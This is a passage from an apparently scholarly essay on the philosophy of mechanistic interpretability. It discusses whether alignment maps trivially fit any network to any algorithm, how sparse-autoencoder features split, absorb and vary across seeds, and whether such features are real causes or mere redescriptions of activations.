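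A good experiment can therefore break a correlation between variables while keeping the quantities that later layers read within their usual ranges. It can still create unusual combinations like those Liu and Chen planted, so researchers need other evidence. They can inspect the weights, which would show that the output ignores B. This is harder in deeper networks. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found no direction in GPT-2's residual stream after the eighth layer that every later component ignores, so they had to limit the check to the three Name Mover heads.

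Finding inputs that separate the variables is better still, because the patch can then copy states that really occur. Joshi and colleagues describe texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. No method can determine from such texts which one a feature represents, but a researcher can write cheerful and gloomy texts on the same topic. Wang and colleagues did something similar with names and positions in GPT-2. Where no such inputs exist, a researcher can separate the variables artificially, but should report which states the patch created and compare the result with a patch of the whole component. In GPT-2's name task, that comparison supported the direction in the residual stream and counted against the one in the hidden values.

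## Whether any network can be mapped to any algorithm

A patch can succeed by opening a pathway that the network never uses. A test of whether a network implements a whole algorithm can also succeed because of the alignment map, the function that re-expresses activations as the algorithm's variables. A flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself, and the network then passes the test regardless of what it computes.

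The triviality arguments of Putnam and Searle rely on a similar freedom to choose the mapping. Someone can label a stone's state at noon A, its state a minute later B, and its state a minute after that A. If any mapping of states is enough to count as running a program, the stone has run one that goes through the states A, B, A.

Chalmers ruled out such labels by requiring that the causal relations also match, even under changes that never happen. Causal abstraction has the same requirement. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that nearly any network can meet it for nearly any algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard this result as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, because it holds even under the causal conditions that were supposed to block them.

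### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns interventions that set variables to values they take on some input, or after another intervention of this kind. It allows any alignment map that works on one layer at a time and loses no information. Given five assumptions, it guarantees a map under which the network matches the algorithm exactly:

- Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
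- Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights have this property with probability 1, ignoring rounding.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it. Language models could break this rule, because they have more tokens than dimensions, but earlier work suggests that they rarely do.
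- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Because of the last assumption, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network, so a network that adds cannot be mapped to an algorithm that multiplies.

The thirteen-variable network for the same-or-different task violates the second assumption, because its first hidden layer holds only differences. Inputs that begin (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same activation there if their second pairs agree. An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object would need to tell these inputs apart, but no map can recover that distinction from the layer's activations.

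### How the proof works

Suppose a network solves the same-or-different task for objects that are 0 or 1, so that there are 16 inputs, and suppose its activations at some layer differ for all 16. Take the algorithm that computes B1, whether the first pair match, and leaves the rest to the final step. A map for this algorithm could work as follows:

1. Number the inputs from 1 to 16, and let the map turn the activation for input k into the pair (k, k). Either number is enough to identify the input.
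2. Assign the first number to B1. To find the value of B1, look up whether the first pair match in the input with that number.
3. Copy B1 from input 9 into a run on input 3. This gives (9, 3). No input produces that pair, so the map is free to send it back to any activation not already in use.
4. Work out the algorithm's answer. If input 9 is (1, 0, 0, 1) and input 3 is (1, 1, 0, 1), then B1 is now 0 and the second pair differ, so the answer is "yes". Send (9, 3) to an unused activation that makes the network answer "yes".
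5. Do the same for the other 239 mixed pairs.

There is always an unused activation because a network's scores change smoothly, so any activation that clearly leads to "yes" has infinitely many neighbours that also do, far more than the numbered inputs and their combinations can use up. For an algorithm with several steps, the spare number at each layer carries everything forward, and the same procedure works at the next layer.

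The table's 240 entries contain the whole algorithm, and the network contributes only some activations that lead to "yes" and others that lead to "no". Every mixed pair puts the network into a state that no input produces. Measuring the distance from natural states may not reveal this, because the table can place each mixed pair extremely close to a natural activation that has the same answer.

### Maps for networks that cannot do the task

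Proving that such a map exists doesn't show that researchers would find one, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on real networks using distributed alignment search. The simplest maps assigned variables to whole neurons, others were rotations, and the most flexible were reversible neural networks, which can compute complicated functions that can be undone exactly. Reversible networks become more powerful with more layers.

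On the same-or-different task, where guessing scores about 50%, the rotations reproduced the earlier finding that accuracy falls sharply in the network's third layer. The reversible maps scored close to 100% in every layer for the two algorithms that compute an equality relation. The earlier inference that the later layers no longer hold the two relations separately therefore depended on allowing only rotations. On untrained networks with random weights, the most powerful map still scored over 80% for the algorithm with both relations.

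The algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed near 50% accuracy with every map, although no two of 1,280,000 inputs shared an activation. A map trained on that many examples scored no more than 55% even on those examples. A map trained on only 1,000 scored over 99% on its training examples, so it could memorise a small set but not a large one. Training the network had also squeezed together the activations of inputs that agree on both equality relations, leaving the first object's identity only in tiny differences between them. In the third layer, the closest such pair was about 45 times closer than the closest pair that disagreed, compared with about twice as close among the inputs themselves.

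The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, much like the position information in GPT-2's name circuit. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the reversible maps scored 100% on models of every size with random weights. Full training on billions of words somewhat reduced this apparent match with the algorithm in the two small models.

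These results go beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover networks that fail the task. Strictly, such a network cannot match the algorithm, because applying the map and then undoing it without changing a variable returns the original activation, and the network gives its usual wrong answers. Interchange accuracy misses this because it scores only patched runs, and the source is almost always a different input from the base. Even when the two inputs agree on the variable, so that the patch should change nothing, a flexible map can use the patch to correct the network's answer. Reporting the network's ordinary accuracy alongside its interchange accuracy reveals the problem.

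How powerful a map must be depends on what the network has learned. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was close to perfect throughout training, even before then. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only as training went on. Rotations roughly tracked the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only when it was fully trained.

### Control without evidence of use

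A successful interchange is evidence that a network uses a variable only if success would be less likely when the network doesn't use it. With a flexible map, a perfect match exists either way, and the experiments show that researchers can often find one in networks that plainly don't use the variable. Causal realists, who hold that features are causes in their own right, therefore can't cite success under such a map as evidence that the variable is a step the network uses.

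It also undermines a test that might have separated a high-level variable from its realizer. The test checks whether the effect stays the same when the realizer changes but the variable's value does not. The table above passes, because copying B1 from any input whose first pair differs gives the same answer. But the table's author built it to do so, and the network's later layers need not treat those 8 inputs alike in any ordinary run.

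Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that an unrestricted map is faultless on a minimal interventionist view, because it lets someone set each variable separately and get exactly the output the algorithm predicts. So nearly any variable can be used to control the output, at least for the inputs that the map covers. An interventionist who wants "cause" to mean more than this has to restrict the map.

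A failure to find a variable can still be informative. If a powerful, well-trained map cannot find it, the network may have discarded the information, as the thirteen-variable network does with the first object. Or the search may have failed, as it did for one of five training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, which had learned the task but gave a poor match even with a reversible map.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

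The problem can also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively for every explanation, assigning variables only to whole neurons. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits, subsets of the network that compute XOR by themselves. They found 85, and each circuit had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. One reason there are so many interpretations is that a neuron's activation can be read in several ways. If a unit adds two inputs that are 0 or 1, its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as true, and AND if only 2 does.

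They then started from algorithms instead, and tested two of the many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. Both could be mapped to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, with 159 different assignments in total. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search starting from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search starting from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment.

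Some of these explanations are at least partly compatible. A unit that holds a count of the active inputs contains both OR and AND, and a network may store a variable in two places. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so the tests have few cases that could distinguish the explanations. Training networks on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. The problem isn't confined to networks that do only logic, since the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has made the same count for a large language model.

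*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if each lets us predict and control it well enough. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. This answer suits an engineer, but it doesn't settle which intermediate state caused a particular output, because the competing explanations identify different states.

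### Restricting the map

Most researchers allow only linear maps, usually rotations. A rotation of 16 numbers has 120 adjustable quantities, so it cannot act as a lookup table for more than a few inputs. There is also reason to expect linear encoding in a transformer, because each part of the network reads the residual stream through a matrix, so information that lies along directions is directly available to it. Researchers have used linear maps to locate variables in studies of arithmetic, sentiment, syntax, factual recall and game playing. But Geiger, Harding and Icard note that this work assumes linearity, so although it shows that linear maps often work, it can't show how much they miss.

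The evidence against linear encoding varies in strength. The small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in a vector's length are a clear exception to it. One group found a non-linear representation of the board in a model trained on Othello, but another later read the board out linearly. Language models arrange the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, which Sutter and colleagues cite as evidence of non-linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the same kind of finding as a linear feature with more than one dimension. On their description, distributed alignment search can handle a circle, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains it and an interchange can copy both of its coordinates.

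Restricting the search to linear maps prevents the theorem from applying, but a successful result can still be misleading. A rotation of 4,000 numbers has about 8 million adjustable quantities, which gives the search a lot of freedom, and linear searches have found directions that work through hidden pathways. In the Pythia experiments, a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. The restricted method also can't establish whether a network encodes a variable linearly, because a low score could mean that the variable is absent or that it is encoded nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear encoding because rotations followed the model's learning so closely, but they say they cannot justify this formally.

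Another reply is to allow any map and penalise complicated ones. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, the classifiers that read facts off activations, because a powerful probe can learn the task itself. They tried measuring how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting the information needed to describe the probe. None of these settled how complex a probe should be allowed to be, and there is no obvious limit for alignment maps either. Among the XOR networks, simplicity did not single out one explanation. However, comparing models does not require a limit. If a one-layer map matches the trained model but fails on the same model with random weights, the match depends on training and not on the map alone.

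A philosopher might instead require that the variables be representations, on an account that doesn't rely on the alignment map. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". Such an account would have to settle what an internal state represents before anyone assigns it to a variable. This is hard for intermediate states, because we usually settle what they represent by their causal role, and the algorithm describes that role. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that any such account must rest on something besides interventionism. A defender could, for example, count only states that training shaped for a purpose. That would exclude random networks, but there would still be many maps to choose from for a trained network.

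### Whether the map works on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard favour the last reply, which is to accept the weak notion of implementation and ask which implementations explain anything. Researchers see only a sample of a network's behaviour but want to know what it will do on other inputs and after further training. A useful mapping therefore has to help predict the network's behaviour in cases that nobody used to build the mapping.

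The table for 16 inputs fails this test completely, because it has no entries for other inputs. The Pythia experiments show a milder failure. The main experiments used new test sentences but reused names from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names absent from the training data, they found no match for the random 410-million-parameter model, even with a reversible map. For the trained model, the reversible map still scored 100% and the rotation scored reasonably high. So the successes on random weights depended on familiar names, and a non-linear map does not always overfit.

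This reply is the most useful of the four, but it doesn't remove the problem. On the same-or-different task, the random networks scored over 80% on objects that weren't used to train the map. Presumably the random layers preserved the objects well enough for the map to compare them itself. A map that has learned to solve the task will work on new inputs even if the network can't solve it. Researchers can rule out memorising by testing on new inputs, but they also need a random network as a control to rule out a map that does the computation itself.

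A better test is to predict what the network does without patching. Huang and colleagues did this for altered versions of a task, such as the price question in another currency. Roughly, as Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the result, the models answered correctly when they had fitted the new input into an algorithm they already used. A map that solved the task by itself would do badly at such predictions, because it would find the right value of the variable on every input, including those the network answers wrongly.

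## Features that change with the size of the dictionary

Unlike distributed alignment search, a sparse autoencoder does not need an algorithm that a researcher has proposed in advance. Researchers train it on a network's activations alone and name the features afterwards. But they have to choose the number of entries in the dictionary beforehand, and dictionaries of different sizes contain different features. This casts some doubt on whether the features are real parts of the network, and they can't be causes if they aren't real.

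### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. For an activation x:

1. The encoder computes the amount of every entry, f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). Each row of the matrix W_enc holds one entry's reading numbers, which measure its amount in the activation, and b_enc shifts the point at which each entry becomes active. The ReLU lets most entries stay at 0.
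2. The decoder computes a reconstruction, x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. It multiplies each entry's direction, a column of W_dec, by the entry's amount, and adds up the results and a constant.
3. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the amounts of all the entries. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active and makes the reconstruction worse. The directions must have length one, or training could shrink the penalty by making the directions long and the amounts small. TopK versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest amounts.

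The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder has no term for concepts or for the network's output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes sparse autoencoders as a correlational method. Testing whether a dictionary entry affects the output requires a separate experiment.

### Splitting and combining

In 2023 Anthropic's researchers noticed that an entry in a small dictionary could become several entries in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts the example of an entry for base64, a way of writing data as plain text. In a larger dictionary, three entries replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet found that a larger dictionary had entries for particular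 chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

A larger dictionary may describe the same information as a smaller one in finer detail, or it may contain information that the smaller one missed. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and copied entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction improves if the copied entry adds new information and gets worse if the entry duplicates what is already there, because the same information is then counted twice.

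Adding entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one tended to improve the smaller one when the added entries overlapped by less than 0.7 with everything already in it. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest entries in the smallest dictionary overlapped with it by only about 0.3.

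Other entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary entries at once, which splitting doesn't explain. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries writes a blue square as 1 of "blue" plus 1 of "square", for a total of 2. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, can write it as 1.41 of "blue square". Both reconstructions are exact, so the smaller total gives the nine-entry dictionary a lower loss, although the network has only six features.

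Leask and colleagues tested whether real entries are combinations of this kind by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each direction. It broke an entry for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the pieces picked the correct original entry out of five 73% of the time. But the pieces captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein entry could also contain something specific to Einstein.

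"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further, and concludes that no single dictionary size provides such a set. Its experiments used two small models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

### Absorption

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 with one entry for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants a feature for "starts with L" can use both. They also found a more troublesome variant, absorption, in which a general entry fails to activate on some cases because a more specific entry activates instead.

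"A is for Absorption" describes an experiment in which a language model was asked for the first letters of words. One entry in a dictionary of about 16,000 seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", where an entry for that word was active instead. The "short" entry's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a probe had learned for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general entry's similarity. But the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

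Chanin and colleagues found that setting the "short" entry to 0 reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than setting any other entry to 0. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the entry's direction and repeated the ablation, it had no significant effect. So the entry influenced the spelling through the general feature it had absorbed.

Absorption follows from the loss. Let S and T be perpendicular directions of length one for "starts with S" and "short", so that the word "short" produces S + T. With one entry for each direction, both amounts are 1 and the penalty is 2. But the second entry's direction can instead point along S + T, and the first entry can learn to read S minus T, which is 1 on other S words and 0 on "short". The reconstruction is still exact, and the penalty on "short" falls to 1.41. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this for any pair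 of features in which the specific one never occurs without the general one. They also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. The dictionary matched all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

Absorption appeared in all of the hundreds of dictionaries tested, and more often in larger and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, since the measure counts only cases where the general entry does not activate at all and one other entry clearly dominates.

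### Different starting points

The dictionary also depends on the random seed used to start its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the reading numbers and the directions overlapped by at least 0.7. Dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for a model with 160 million parameters shared 42% of their entries, and dictionaries of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

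The overlap between dictionaries shrank as they grew, so larger dictionaries did not converge on a common set of features. Overlap rose with longer training and was higher for autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty than for TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of smaller GPT-2 dictionaries trained with the penalty had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model's description of it predicted well when it would be active. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

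In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries each on the same layer of GPT-2. For each entry in one dictionary, they measured how many of the other 95 contained a close match. The average was about 75%, but most entries had matches in either nearly all of the other dictionaries or almost none.

The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. They also mattered less to the network. The researchers removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones to make up for their rarity, and this still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing the stable ones did. The unstable entries of different dictionaries spanned much the same region of activation space, which had fewer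 effective dimensions than the region the stable entries spanned. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each training run produces its own axes inside a shared region, much as (f, g) and (h1, h2) were two sets of axes for one activation.

### Controls with known answers and random parts

No one has a list of a real network's true features, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 entries, one for each direction. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the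 most common.

One study built dictionaries for real models with one part held at, or close to, its random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on how well descriptions fit the entries, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. An edit through a dictionary entry can therefore succeed even if training has hardly shaped the entry's direction. With more than 70,000 directions, some will probably be good enough by luck. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that a dictionary's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

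Random networks, which showed that the alignment maps were too flexible, are a stricter control here too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights still yielded entries with plausible automatic descriptions. Presumably a random network passes on enough information about its input for an entry to track particular words. A good description therefore shows that an entry follows something in the text, but not that the network learned to represent it.

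### Nested dictionaries and measures of consistency

Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka autoencoders, are designed to keep general entries general. The first thousand entries, say, have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first four thousand, and so on. When the smallest block is used alone, it can't rely on a later entry for "short", so its "starts with S" entry should be less likely to develop a gap there. Gerasimov and colleagues report that an ordering of this kind also made dictionaries more consistent across seeds. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the nested version was one of the three that recovered under 10% of the directions, though it found slightly more of the moderately common ones. The directions in that test occurred independently of each other, so the result is only weak evidence about absorption.

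Other proposals include tying directions to examples in the data and training on text that the model itself wrote. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the entries that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. The resulting dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, with far fewer unstable entries. But the brief training pushed some entries back towards less stable directions, so those directions can't all be useless.

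I would not treat consistency across seeds as a test of truth. Absorption is a predictable result of the loss, so every seed could produce the same gap at "short". A consistency score detects accidents of training but not a bias that all the runs share.

### Does a choice of size make features unreal?

The worry about realism can be put as an argument:

1. Which features exist depends on the size of the dictionary that the researcher trains.
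2. What is real does not depend on a choice like that.
3. So features are not real.

Premise 1 is true of the entries in a dictionary but not of the properties of the network. Training a dictionary doesn't change the network's weights, so the activation for "short" contains the same amount of the "starts with S" direction whether a dictionary gives that direction its own entry, splits it or hides it inside another entry. Joshi and colleagues use the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, one of them magnetised. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. A researcher's tools limit which differences the researcher can discover, but they don't create those differences.

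This reply is easy to make, however, because an activation contains some amount of every direction, including endlessly many that nobody would call a feature. A realist has to say which directions are features without appealing to a dictionary. The natural answer is that features are the directions to which later layers respond systematically, and that this response depends on the network's weights and the inputs it receives. That answer makes premise 1 false, but it also means that a direction's presence in a dictionary is never enough to show that it is a feature.

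Choices affect which real things a description includes, so Premise 2 is less obvious than it sounds. A map at one scale shows Paris, and a more detailed one shows its districts. Both the city and the districts are real, because the mapmaker's choice of scale didn't create them. Base64 and its letters and digits fit this comparison well. Absorption fits badly, since a map of Paris wouldn't have a hole where Montmartre should be. The seed results fit only partly, because two dictionaries of the same size are like maps at the same scale with different borders, although in the unstable region both maps show the territory in roughly the same place.

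Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" argues that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data in fewer bits than a point-by-point list would take, even if the description contains some errors. Two observers can accept different rates of error, see different patterns in the same data, and both be right. Likewise, the features in dictionaries of different sizes could differ and still be real patterns.

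The criterion also counts against some entries. Naming one of three colours takes 1.58 bits, and so does naming one of three shapes. Naming one of nine coloured shapes takes 3.17 bits, the same as naming the colour and shape separately. If colour and shape vary independently, a dictionary with nine entries for coloured shapes saves no bits on each input and is longer than one with six entries for colours and shapes. The sparsity penalty favours the longer dictionary only because the loss doesn't include dictionary length. If blue squares were unusually common, a separate entry for them would save bits, and there would be more reason to consider it a real feature.

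### Tools, several true descriptions, or units still to find

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task. An instrumentalist goes further and holds that features are only tools. This view is fair for dictionary entries, given how well the nearly random ones performed, but less convincing for the "starts with S" direction. That direction carried the spelling information for "short" inside one entry and for other S words inside another, which would be a strange coincidence if it were only a useful fiction.

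Williams and colleagues extend their pluralism about levels to dictionaries. They point out that splitting looks like a problem only if one assumes that a network has one true decomposition. Pluralists still need a way to reject bad descriptions, or they would have to accept the nearly random dictionaries as well. Mueller and colleagues offer four standards: a good explanation uses few parts of the network, covers a wide range of data, explains little besides the behaviour in question and stays faithful to the original model. These standards can conflict, and the weight of each depends on the researcher's goal, so descriptions at more than one level of detail may be acceptable.

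The remaining possibility is that networks do have true units and sparse autoencoders are the wrong method for finding them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers must posit before they can discover them, but don't commit themselves to the features that sparse autoencoders find. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data contained true directions, and most dictionaries missed over 90% of them, so this position is coherent. Disagreement between dictionaries therefore doesn't prove that true units don't exist. But the researchers had put those directions in themselves, and no one has done that for a language model. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. If researchers blame the method for every failure to find such units, the claim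 that they exist risks becoming untestable.

### Two grains, one output

If features at two levels of detail are both real, can both cause the same output? Let a and b be the amounts of the features "starts with lower-case l" and "starts with capital L", whose directions are perpendicular. The direction of the general feature "starts with L" is halfway between them, so its amount is (a + b)/√2. Later layers compute a score for the letter L, a + b, and a score for being a capital, b − a.

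| Edit | a | b | Letter score | Capital score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a word in lower case) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Remove the lower-case feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the general feature | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Swap lower case for capital | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing either the lower-case feature or the general one takes the letter score from 1 to 0, so by the interventionist test both are causes of it. Adding the two effects would give 2 for a score of 1, because they are one contribution under two descriptions. The Name Movers and their backups, by contrast, are separate parts that can each do the job. The swap in the last row changes the specific features but leaves the general one at 0.71, and it changes the capital score but not the letter score. The general feature is therefore the more proportional cause of the letter score, while only the specific features can account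 for the capital score.

If a real model worked like this, steering along both directions would give the same kind of result, and that result would not show that the grains compete. Which grain is informative depends on the output chosen, as it did for the language of the Spanish passage.

The "short" ablations come close to testing this in a language model. The entry specific to "short" was a cause of the model's answer S because it carried the general feature "starts with S". The dictionary's entry for the general feature was already 0 on "short", so setting it to 0 would have changed nothing. A researcher who equated the feature with that entry would have wrongly concluded that the feature plays no part in how the model spells the word.

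## Separate cause or redescription

Suppose researchers find a direction that later layers read, and every patch along it changes the output as predicted. Someone could still object that the feature is a redescription of part of the activation and not a separate cause, so "the feature caused the output" only restates that the activation caused it.

### The case for redescription

The amount of a feature is a known function of the activation, so a complete record of the activations in a run already determines the amount of every feature. In the two-unit example, rewriting a later layer's computation in terms of f and g didn't add a step to it. The network would also run the same way if researchers stopped using the word "spider".

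Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* discusses a similar quantity, total cholesterol. It is the sum of the harmful and protective kinds, so it can't have causal powers that they lack. If it causes heart disease, it does so because its components do. The claim about the total and the claim about its components describe one physiological mechanism at two levels of detail. The amount of "spider" in an activation is also a sum, in which each of the activation's numbers is multiplied by a weight.

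This view also explains why experimenters need not hold a feature's realizer fixed. Someone testing a drug doesn't change the drug while keeping its molecules the same, because they assume that one process leads from the drug to recovery, whichever way they describe it. Baumgartner points out that anyone who thinks the higher-level property is irreducible can't use this justification. They believe in a second cause that always changes together with the first, and they have to explain why it doesn't confound the experiment.

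The claim that a supposed cause only redescribes the underlying physical state is harder to resist for network features than for mental states. Nobody has a formula that computes from a pattern of neural activity whether someone wants a peach, but a researcher who steers along a direction already has the formula for the feature before the experiment begins. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, propose that a physical state might fix only the probabilities of mental states, and argue that this would block the interventionist exclusion argument. This defence doesn't apply to features, because the same activation always contains the same amount of a given direction.

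Claims about features can be informative even if features are redescriptions. "The amount of 'spider' caused the answer" is false if later layers ignore that direction, whereas "the activation caused the answer" is true of every run of every network. Richmond (2022) makes a related point about neuroscience in *How Computation Explains*, arguing that computational explanations work because they help scientists build clear models of the causal structures they are looking for, and that this requires no metaphysics of computation.

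### Identity, and what it gives up

According to the identity theory, a feature is part of the activation under another description, so the two don't compete as causes. The feature can't be the whole activation, since different activations can contain the same amount of a direction. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2.5, 7) have the same component along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is (1.56, 2.08, 0), and differ only in the remainder. If the feature is identical to this component, multiple realization, the occurrence of the same feature in different activations, is no objection to the theory.

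The theory gives up autonomy, the claim that a higher-level property has causal powers that its realizer lacks. Some non-reductive physicalists consider this claim essential, but interpretability researchers may not need it, because locating, removing and steering a feature all work equally well if the feature is a component of the activation.

The identity view is harder to apply to a feature that is not an amount along a direction. In the small same-or-different network with inputs of 0 or 1, the first two hidden units are (1, 0) or (0, 1) when the first pair differs. Their sum is 1 in both cases, so "the first pair differs" could be that sum. But if the inputs range from 0 to 3, the sum can be 1, 2 or 3 when the pair differs. An identity theorist can still identify each occurrence of the feature with the sum on that occasion, but then has to explain what makes these all occurrences of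 one feature.

### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, keep features distinct from their realizers and reject Kim's assumption that a sufficient lower-level state always excludes the higher-level one. In their account, F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold:

- In every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present.
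- In every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

Suppose a drug cures patients at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. "A dose above 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have worked. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would also have worked. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions, so it made the difference to the patient's recovery.

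Their main example comes from experiments by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in a brain region where monkeys encode plans to reach for things. A program used average firing rates from these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy. Many different sequences of firing give the same average. The sequence that occurred on a given occasion was sufficient for the reach, but another sequence encoding the same intention would have led to the same reach. The intention, rather than the particular sequence, therefore made the difference to which target the monkey reached for.

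A condition can be sufficient for an effect without causing it. A man who takes contraceptive pills will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the cause, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them.

List and Menzies then prove that a feature and its realizer can both be difference-makers for the same effect in some systems but not in others. If the effect would survive a change of realizer, the causal relation is realization-insensitive, and the higher-level state excludes the lower one as a cause. In a pigeon trained to peck only at crimson, the lower-level state excludes the higher one, since a red target doesn't guarantee a peck. Both can be causes when the relation is realization-sensitive, meaning the effect would disappear if the higher-level state had a slightly different realizer.

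The small network seems to contain exclusion in both directions. Suppose the second pair match and the first two hidden units are (1, 0). The answer is "no" whenever the first pair differ and "yes" otherwise, so the feature makes a difference to the answer. The state (1, 0) does not, because (0, 1) would also have led to "no". The added output copies only the first unit, so there the state makes the difference and the feature does not.

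Both verdicts depend on treating (0, 1) as a relevantly similar alternative. If the first pair is (1, 0), changing one input gives (0, 0) or (1, 1), which are both matching pairs. Reaching the other realizer, (0, 1), means changing both inputs. If the most similar situations are those with the fewest changed inputs, the pair matches in every nearest alternative to (1, 0), so the answer is "yes" and the added output is 0. By this measure, the feature and its realizer each make a difference to both outputs, and neither excludes the other.

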